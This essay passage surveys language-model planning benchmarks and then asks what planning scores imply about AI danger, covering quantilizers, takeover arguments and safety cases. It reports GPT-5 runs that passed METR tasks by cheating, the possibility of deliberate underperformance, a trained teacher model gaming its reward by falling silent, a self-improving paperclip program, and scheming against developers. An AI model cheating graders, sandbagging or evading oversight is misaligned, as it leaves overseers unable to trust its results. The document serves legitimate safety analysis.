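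Some low scores have little to do with planning. On a trip-planning test in the same study, GPT-5.4 scored 5% and Gemini-3-flash scored 98%. The reference answers count a travel day towards the stay in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards the first city. GPT-5.4 probably did the same.

Careful testers try to rule out such causes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first runs each model on a small set of practice tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use these tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures that don't reflect its ability. After the main test, they check whether the model had enough tokens. These steps bring the score closer to what the model can do, but a better setup might still raise it. A model might also underperform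 on purpose, although METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

A score is a lower bound only if the grading is sound. METR looks for runs in which a model passed by cheating, and it found many by GPT-5. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the grader, and when it graded the same set of answers three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 points. Scores from VAL don't vary in this way.

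### Models that write the planner

A classical planner can't explore every sequence of actions, so it uses a heuristic, a formula that estimates how many more actions it will take to reach the goal from a given state. The planner explores the states with the lowest estimates first. General-purpose planners such as LAMA calculate their estimates from the task description alone, which works in any domain. A heuristic made for one domain can be far more accurate, but until recently a human expert usually had to write it.

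Language models can now write heuristics that guide a planner's search. In a 2025 study, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write them as Python programs, once per domain, and kept the ones that worked best on training tasks. The programs then guided the search on new tasks without further help from the model. In eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, they solved 373 of 720 tasks. FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic, solved 297, and the planner LAMA solved 400, though on different hardware.

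A policy is a program that chooses the next action directly from the current state, without search. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 and two of Google's smaller Gemini models for ten policies and ten heuristics each per domain. They kept the program of each type that did best on ten small training problems and ran it on 90 larger tasks. If a policy returned an illegal action, a few lines of extra code replaced it with a random legal one, so any plan that reached the goal was valid.

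The table shows how many tasks each method solved with a limit of 30 minutes per task. For each domain, the last method uses the training problems to choose between the policy alone and a search guided by both programs.

| Domain | LAMA | Search with a model's heuristic | Model's policy | Choice of policy or search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (90) | 61 | 33 | 90 | 90 |
| Transport (90) | 66 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
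| Spanner (90) | 30 | 46 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers (90) | 67 | 32 | 12 | 35 |
| Sokoban (90) | 40 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| Floortile (90) | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **All ten domains (900)** | **557** | **397** | **563** | **630** |

The policies solved every task in six domains and at most 12 in each of the other four. They seem to succeed where a simple rule leads to the goal, like the two-step rule for blocks, but Sokoban has no such rule.

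Even so, a simple rule is more reliable as a program than as a series of steps that a model writes out, because a program can apply the rule for a thousand steps without losing track of the current state. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, solved only about 70% of its Blocksworld and Transport tasks when it wrote the plans itself. The comparison is rough because these were different tasks, though they came from the same competition's domains.

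On several Transport tasks, the policies' plans were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policies sometimes picked random actions that undid earlier ones.

### Proofs that a plan is the shortest

A search guided by a heuristic can also guarantee a shortest plan, as long as the heuristic never overestimates how many actions remain. The standard method, A\*, always extends the partial plan with the lowest total of actions so far plus the estimate. Because the estimate is never too high, completing a partial plan takes at least as many actions as its total. So when a finished plan of 20 actions has the lowest total, every alternative needs at least 20.

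Testing can't establish that a heuristic never overestimates, because this has to hold in every state of every task, including tasks much larger than the ones tested. LeanPlan, a system that Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) describe in *LeanPlan*, requires a proof instead. Its heuristics are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Each proof has to establish two things:

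1. The estimate is zero whenever the goal is met.
2. No action lowers the estimate by more than one.

Any plan has to bring the estimate down to zero, so a state with an estimate of seven needs at least seven actions.

One of the heuristics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote is for the lift domain:

estimate = 2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers in the lift) + (floors the lift still has to visit)

A waiting passenger takes two actions, getting in and getting out, while a passenger already inside only has to get out. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with Bob inside, Ann is waiting on floor 2, and both want to go to floor 3. The estimate is 5, with 2 for Ann, 1 for Bob and 2 for the floors. The shortest plan also has five actions, which are to go to floor 2, let Ann in, go to floor 3, let Ann out and let Bob out.

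In other cases, the estimate is too low. If Ann wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and Bob wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2, the estimate is 6, but the shortest plan takes 7 actions because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice. An estimate that is too low slows the search, but the search still finds the shortest plan.

For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol received the rules, a set of training tasks and a library of existing proofs. It wrote a heuristic and a proof, tested them and revised them until it could find no way to improve the heuristic. A separate program then checked the result and rejected any proof that used Lean's commands for skipping steps. The model tried about ten heuristics per domain, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average. It produced a heuristic with a correct proof for all 13 domains.

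Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, and gave each five minutes per task. Three of the domains were new and unpublished, so the model's training data can't have included them.

| Tasks | LeanPlan without a heuristic | Scorpion | LeanPlan with the model's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (90) | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| Spanner (90) | 30 | 30 | 72 |
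| Transport (90) | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| All ten competition domains (900) | 154 | 221 | 281 |
| Three new domains (270) | 8 | 51 | 67 |

More than half of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion in the competition domains comes from Spanner, where its heuristic detects when too few usable spanners are left to tighten all the nuts. Without Spanner, LeanPlan leads 209 to 191. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains, but LeanPlan did especially well on large tasks. It solved 53 of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, while Scorpion solved 13.

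The guarantee covers only tasks that meet the proof's assumptions, for example that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions first and rejects tasks that violate them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also exposed a mistake in the competition's training tasks, where a tile with a robot on it was marked as clear, so a second robot could move onto it.

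LeanPlan also needs a complete formal description of the task, and its guarantee holds only to the extent that the description is accurate. When such a description is available, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to find shortest solutions to sliding puzzles is only weak evidence about whether it can help a system find shortest plans.

### A million steps without a mistake

Long plans fail when errors compound, but a system can catch errors as it goes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and gave it one move at a time:

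1. The model receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move.
2. It answers with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking the same question until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into the next prompt, and the process starts again.

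The system solved the puzzle without a single mistake, using more than three million calls to the model.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The chance of finishing the puzzle is this number multiplied by itself once for every move:

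| Errors per answer | One answer per move | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With one error in 1,000 answers and no voting, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The vote lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains practical on much longer tasks.

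The size of the pieces also matters, because two answers that each cover many moves are less likely to agree on all of them. By the paper's formulas, if the model makes mistakes on 1% of moves, pieces of 100 moves would cost about twice as much in total as single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model makes the same mistake every time, more votes won't correct it. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away long answers helped with these. About 10% of the model's answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones, probably because its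 answers ran longer when its reasoning was confused.

The experiment shows reliable execution but not search, because every prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately to separate following instructions from having insights. They note that models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. As in the ten-disc case, the plan carries no bits for an executor who knows the rule.

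The puzzle is also unusually easy to split. The designers decided in advance what counts as a step, and the position of 20 discs fits in a few lines, so each call starts with all the information it needs. The paper acknowledges that finding a good way to split an arbitrary task is an open question. In many real projects, a person taking over halfway through would need to know what the others had tried and why it failed.

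### Changing the planner or the executor

Researchers can measure how much ability passes through a written plan by giving the same plan to different executors, or by having one executor carry out plans from different planners.

Every call in the Tower of Hanoi experiment used the same plan. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded with voting but would almost certainly have failed without it. Sinha and colleagues also kept the plan fixed when they had models compute running totals, and the models' limits ranged from six steps to more than 2,000. How much a correct plan achieves can therefore depend heavily on the system that carries it out.

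La Malfa and colleagues tested the same model in two conditions. In one, the model read the task in English and wrote the plan itself. In the other, it translated the task into PDDL, and a classical planner found the plan. The model could correct its PDDL description up to four times, using error messages from the planner and a checker.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with a planner |
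|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

On logistics with misleading names, the outside planner raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 90 points, making it about 14 times as likely to succeed (a gain of 3.8 bits). The planner added nothing to Gemini-3-flash, which had almost no failures to fix. Someone who knew only GPT-5.4's unaided scores would have badly underestimated the whole system. GPT-5.4 still had to understand the task well enough to describe it, however. GPT-5-mini's uneven grading could shift these scores by several points, which is too little to explain GPT-5.4's gain.

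An outside planner can also make results worse. On the longest Sokoban corridors, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% of tasks alone and 20% with a planner. A likely reason is miscounted squares, as in SokoBench. The 78% contrasts with the results in SokoBench, where models failed almost completely on corridors of this length. GPT-5 solved 34% of them alone in La Malfa and colleagues' test.

LeanPlan offers a cleaner comparison, because VAL checked every plan and the search program was the same with and without the model's heuristic. In the three new domains, the heuristic raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 67, a gain of 3.1 bits. The gain over Scorpion is only 0.4 bits.

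These experiments all take place in closed formal worlds. Wu and colleagues' setup is closer to how people use agents. They found that the planner mattered most and that a much smaller model could do the acting. This seems to contradict the Tower of Hanoi result, in which success depended entirely on execution, but the two are consistent if the individual actions in Wu and colleagues' tasks were easy and choosing them was hard. In tasks like that, a strong planner can pass on much of its ability to a weak executor through the plan.

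An experiment that combined strong and weak planners with strong and weak executors would show both effects. Suppose a weak executor completes 10% of some tasks with its own plans and 40% with a strong model's plans. The strong model's plans then carry 2 bits more than the executor's own. If a strong executor completes 60% of the tasks with either set of plans, the strong model's plans add nothing for that executor. A planning test without an executor can't distinguish these cases.

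### Tasks that take hours or days

In most real work, people plan as they go rather than writing a complete plan and following it. METR measures how well agents do when they can use tools, see the results and change course. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. Each model attempts every task six times.

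METR summarises the results as a "time horizon", the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. It assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's horizon, β is how quickly success falls with task length, and σ again turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

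GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours.

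By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements that included much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

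The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. In METR's earlier set of 228 tasks, 31 took at least eight hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

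Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

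These results look very different from the same models' planning scores. GPT-5 solved at most 30% of 8-puzzles in one attempt, but it completed about half of the software tasks that take an expert a little over two hours. Much of the difference must come from what the tasks require, since a model can know a lot about software and still lose track of sliding tiles. But feedback and further attempts also matter. They more than doubled GPT-5's score on the 8-puzzle, and an agent writing software gets feedback whenever it runs its code.

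METR's example of a long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody could write a complete plan for this in advance, so a test that asks for one can't measure how well a model would do the task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or AI calls could do them at the same time. The moves in the Tower of Hanoi do build on one another, but the next move depends only on the current position, whereas in METR's example it also matters what the agent has already tried.

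Being able to revise a plan doesn't guarantee success. The older models in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' online test, where they could revise, did worse than when they planned everything in advance. A 50% success rate across tasks also doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect checker and many attempts, it would have solved only about two-thirds.

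METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually grade. Agents do worse when the task is messier or when people judge the work as a whole. METR tested this directly in its November update by asking models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

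### What a single-plan score can limit

A model's score on single, unaided plans is a reasonable estimate of how often its plans will work on similar tasks, in a similar setup, when someone carries them out literally without checking them or trying again. The estimate is relevant to a person who asks a chatbot for a plan and has one chance to use it.

The score also limits how much a surrounding system can add on the same tasks. No system can succeed more than 100% of the time, so if a model alone succeeds with probability p, the system can add at most

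log₂ (1 ÷ p) bits.

A model that already solves 25% of the tasks can gain at most 2 bits. GPT-5.4 solved 7.3% of the logistics tasks with misleading names, so it could gain at most 3.8 bits, and an outside planner supplied all of them.

This limit is weakest when the score is close to zero. At one error per 1,000 moves, voting adds about 1,500 bits to a model's chance of solving the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. A test also can't distinguish between very small chances of success. A model that fails all 200 tasks in a test might succeed once in a thousand attempts, once in a million or never, and the limit is 10 bits in the first case and 20 bits in the second. The ceiling argument relies on planning scores where they limit a system least, because it is about outcomes that a single unaided plan would almost never reach.

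A system's other parts have their own requirements. A classical planner needs a complete formal description of the problem, voting needs a task that splits into small steps, and revising a plan needs feedback that arrives in time to be useful. When a project offers none of these, the model's own judgment matters much more. Designing a useful test of AI ability is closer to that situation than stacking blocks is, and the models of late 2026 did badly at it.

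## What does a planning score say about danger?

The first two steps of the ceiling argument are that danger comes from plans that achieve hard-to-reach outcomes, and that writing such plans takes planning skill. Some writers on AI risk hold a much stronger version of the first step. They think almost any plan that could reach a sufficiently ambitious goal would be deadly, whoever or whatever wrote it. If they are right, low planning scores are reassuring and the recent rise in scores is alarming. But a planning score measures only how often plans reach their goals, and the disagreement over this stronger version is mostly about what else the plans do along the way.

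### Are successful plans dangerous in themselves?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger imagines the space of all plans that can be written in a formal language, weighted by length. Someone draws one at random, knowing only that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

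1. The goal is so hard that success usually requires gaining knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
2. Almost any plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.
3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI.

These reasons hold even if the planner doesn't want anything. Bensinger thinks the claim sounds strange only because people wrote nearly all the impressive plans we know of, and people have similar values and ways of thinking.

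The reasons make it plausible that a random successful plan would be reckless, but don't establish that it would be lethal. Seizing resources makes success more likely, but it also makes a plan longer and gives it more ways to fail. One commenter on the post saw no reason for lethal plans to outnumber the rest once shorter plans are given more weight. Nobody can settle this by sampling such plans.

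Another argument for locating the danger in plans is a story about a developer who has built an excellent text predictor with no goals of its own. The developer prompts it for a way to get a lot of paperclips, and its answer is to buy them online. When the developer requests something more creative, the model writes a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for ideas and carries them out. The developer reads the program and doesn't run it. In another version of the story, the developer runs it, and some of its repeated calls to the model produce improvements to the program itself, such as shared records and better coordination. The result is a self-improving system that pursues paperclips regardless of the consequences, even though the text predictor wrote the program only because it was a good answer to the question.

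The story assumes a very capable model, since the program has to recover from its own errors without human help. GPT-4 could hardly have written it. But the story ends well only because a person reads the program and decides not to run it, and today's coding agents routinely run the code they write.

The program can be short because the model, the computers and the online shops already exist. A short plan can have very large effects when it relies on what other people have already built. Suppose an engineer could black out a region with one command, and has a one in eight chance of thinking of it unaided. A plan that names the command adds at most 3 bits of optimization, because it can only raise that chance from one in eight to certainty. The command's power comes from years of other people's work. A plan can be dangerous in this way without achieving a hard-to-reach outcome, so the first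 step of the ceiling argument doesn't cover it.

### Do models write the plans that people would write?

The main objection to Bensinger's claim is that language models don't draw at random from all successful plans. They learn from human text, so when asked for a plan they produce something like what a competent person would suggest. Critics of his post added that any way of producing plans amounts to random sampling from some distribution, so the conclusion depends entirely on the distribution.

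Bensinger replies that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud. He doubts that text predictors could do something like brain emulation, but thinks any that did would be alien inside.

A more specific reply is that developers no longer train models only to predict text. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of it. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo, a program trained partly this way to play the board game Go, made a move that commentators took for a mistake but that proved pivotal.

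Developers have often limited this drift by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that training with this penalty is equivalent to updating a belief on evidence, where the original model supplies the starting probabilities and the reward serves as the evidence. Plans that earn more reward become more likely, but the original probabilities still carry weight, and a larger penalty gives them more.

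The largest gains in planning scores came from training that rewards correct answers, so the objection is least reassuring for the models with the best scores.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a type of planner called a quantilizer, which makes this dispute more exact. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented at a conference in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a baseline that gives each possible plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to choose it. It ranks the plans by their predicted success at achieving the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always picks the best plan.

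Suppose 1,000 people each write a plan to raise money for a hospital, and five of the plans involve fraud. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 picks one at random from the 100 plans that would raise the most. If fraud pays well, all five may be among those 100, which raises the chance of fraud from 0.5% to 5%, the maximum possible. A maximizer would choose fraud every time if the most profitable plan involved it.

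The general rule takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of plan a. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so their probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1 again. For every plan, then, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a) ÷ q. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

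The last sum is the expected harm of the baseline, so choosing from the best fraction q multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. Always landing in the best fraction q counts here as −log₂ q bits of optimization, so b bits multiply expected harm by at most 2^b.

| Bits | Fraction kept | Expected harm rises at most | Chance of disaster, if it is one in a million under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
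| 1 | 1/2 | 2 times | At most 1 in 500,000 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 times | At most 1 in 62,500 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 times | At most about 1 in 980 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 times | No limit |

This is the closest thing to a proof of the ceiling argument, because it shows that, under certain conditions, limited optimization can do only limited harm. Picking the best of 16 independent attempts also multiplies expected harm by at most 16.

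Bensinger's random draw is a quantilizer whose baseline is all the plans anyone could write, and q is the tiny share of them that succeed. His critics replace that baseline with the plans people would write. If one human plan in 16 achieves the goal, picking only successful plans multiplies expected harm by at most 16, so the critics have good reason to feel reassured. If the goal is so ambitious that only one human plan in a trillion achieves it, the bound allows a trillionfold increase. The successful plans may still be harmless, but their closeness to human plans no longer shows that they are safe.

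### When the bound gives no protection

The bound applies only to a planner that chooses at random among the good plans, as a quantilizer does. A maximizer also always chooses a plan from the best sixteenth, so it scores the same 4 bits, but it might always choose one with a baseline probability of one in a billion. Any harm from that plan then becomes a billion times as likely. Two planners can therefore have the same planning score and very different effects on expected harm.

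The bound is also only as good as the baseline. If people's own plans often do damage, a quantilizer can make the damage many times worse and still stay within the bound. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem when the baseline is a model of people, not people themselves. A good predictor has to give some probability to actions it can't rule out, including actions that people would never take. Suppose people never write a certain plan, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the plan ranks highest for the goal, a quantilizer that keeps the best 1/1,024 will choose it every time. The bound allows this because the plan is only 1,000 times as likely as it was under the model, even though people would never have written it.

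Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised predictor that learned from people's behaviour. Whenever something simple happens for the first time, a system can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing strategy while staying close to the predictor, no matter how those people behaved. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

They also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student and another a teacher, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They tried two limits on how far the teacher's behavior could move from the original model's. Under the looser limit, an average of 20 nats (about 29 bits) over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the replies gave silence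 a neutral rating worth half the maximum reward. Under the tighter limit of 10 nats (about 14 bits), the teacher often fell silent but couldn't stay silent. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the original teacher beat the trained one 89% of the time at the looser limit and 85% at the tighter one.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. So the trained teacher's behavior had probably diverged more from that of people than from that of the original model. Cohen and colleagues call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure their theory predicts.

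A limit on the average, like the one in this experiment, is also weaker than a quantilizer's limit on every plan. Under an average limit of 10 bits, a planner could write a plan one time in ten that the original model would write only once in 10³⁰ attempts. That plan takes about 100 bits, but at that frequency it adds only about 10 bits to the average.

The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm is also weaker when it plans one step at a time. If it chooses a whole plan from the best sixteenth, expected harm rises by a factor of at most 16. If it makes ten decisions in a row and chooses each from the best sixteenth, a particular sequence can become 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but needs an extra assumption about how harm arises.

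Finally, the bound requires that harm never go below zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers plans that can also have hidden benefits. Suppose 10% of human plans do 1,000 units of hidden damage and 1% bring 10,000 units of hidden benefit, so that human plans do no net harm on average. If the damaging plans are also the best ones for the stated goal, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 picks only those. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this as the realistic case for fully general tasks, since actions can have distant effects that nobody foresees.

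Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with flawed scoring. In a pinball game, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. Programs that maximized the flawed scores got poor true scores, and quantilizers did better in all three games. Quantilizers beat plain imitation only in a game about making a simulated robot hop forward, and the margin was substantial only when they copied the best 1% of the demonstrations. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than imitation.

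### Effects that planning tests leave out

Using Taylor's bound requires knowing how much harm the baseline plans do, and planning tests can't measure this. MIRI's example of hidden harm is a program that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The standard block and logistics tests have no equivalent of the crash, since blocks can't break, trucks can't hit anyone, and any final arrangement that meets the goal counts as a success.

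Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan is to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B, which leaves C on the table. If C's owner wanted it to stay on top of A, the plan would need two more steps to put it back. A checker accepts the four-step plan because the goal doesn't mention C, and a test that rewards short plans would score it above the six-step one.

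Adding C to the goal solves the problem here, but in a real project somebody would have to think of every such condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whom Cohen and colleagues cite, show that when resources are limited, a system that optimizes only some of the features people care about can do arbitrarily badly on the rest, because it takes resources away from them.

Travel-planning tests come a little closer to measuring unwanted effects, since they include needs that the request doesn't spell out. But an unsuitable hotel mainly hurts the traveler who asked for the plan. The tests don't include harm to bystanders, so whether a plan is valid is no evidence of whether the model would avoid such harm.

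### Low scores as evidence of safety

AI developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. They do this in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

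The argument from inability has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the AI runs on unmonitored computers. Clymer and colleagues list six conditions for it, and planning scores meet them poorly:

| Condition | What planning research offers |
|---|---|
| A team of specialists has identified ways in which users or the AI could cause a catastrophe | No such list, because the tasks come from planning research |
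| An AI that fails the test tasks could not carry out any of these strategies | A classical planner or a person can do the searching for it |
| The AI fails even after fine-tuning on the tasks | Fine-tuning raised Gemma 2 9B to 99.2% on familiar block tasks |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability | A fine-tuned planner scored 0% on renamed tasks, which reasoning models can solve |
| The AI stays unable while it is in use, even if people modify it | An outside planner raised GPT-5.4 from 7.3% to 100% on renamed logistics tasks |
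| The specialists are about as good as users at finding dangerous strategies, including ones that use added software | Added software raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 5.6% to 95.6% on TravelPlanner |

Planning researchers didn't design their tests to measure danger, so these gaps are not flaws in the tests. Published work on inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model isn't capable of causing a particular harm, uses tasks much closer to that harm. For example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, derives its test tasks from ways a model could assist cyberattacks.

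Even so, reviewers have found such arguments weak. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the developers had not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests, that some tests were narrow, and that the tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested. More fundamentally, the reviewers argue that observing an opaque system's behavior can't by itself justify a high-stakes decision to deploy it.

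*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says there is a strong case for dropping the inability part of such an argument and relying on controls instead. It lists as a serious open problem the possibility that tools, memory and surrounding software give a system abilities that the tested model lacked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the same problem with testing components separately when the important behavior comes from combining them. Testing a model's planning without giving it tools is a clear example.

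Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability also hold only temporarily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on such arguments and that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross the relevant thresholds. Planning improved so quickly that a safety case relying on GPT-4's failures at block stacking would have needed replacing about a year and a half later, when o1-preview appeared.

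The same thing has happened in areas closer to real danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability. Four months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. None of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so only in that third area could OpenAI still argue that the models were safe because they lacked the capability.

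According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company acknowledged that it could no longer clearly rule out the next level of dangerous autonomy. Its tests were becoming too easy, and its judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions.

Narrower claims of inability may hold for longer. In one of its safety assessments, Anthropic argues that a model could not have undermined the company's tests of the model's alignment, partly because of its limited reliability on complex tasks. Such a claim covers a single strategy in a known setting, and the developer can combine it with other evidence. A low score on a task that resembles that strategy, in the same setting and with the same tools, would be much stronger evidence for the claim than a low score on block stacking.

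### Readable plans and borrowed skill

Good planning could even make AI safer if the plans are in plain language. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue this for language agents, programs that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to update them. They wrote when GPT-4 was the leading language model, and they think such agents avoid three familiar problems.

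A formal reward can fail to capture what people want. Researchers once tried to teach an AI system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent can follow the instruction to stack the bricks. AI systems can also confuse means with ends. For example, a system that trained with many chests and few keys may keep collecting keys it doesn't need, whereas a language agent can work out that extra keys are useless. People or weaker AI systems can also read a language agent's plans to look for dangerous ones and stop them.

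An estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if AI reaches human-level generality. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's illustrative calculations lower this to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much they assume language agents help at each step. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so they mainly show how strongly the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

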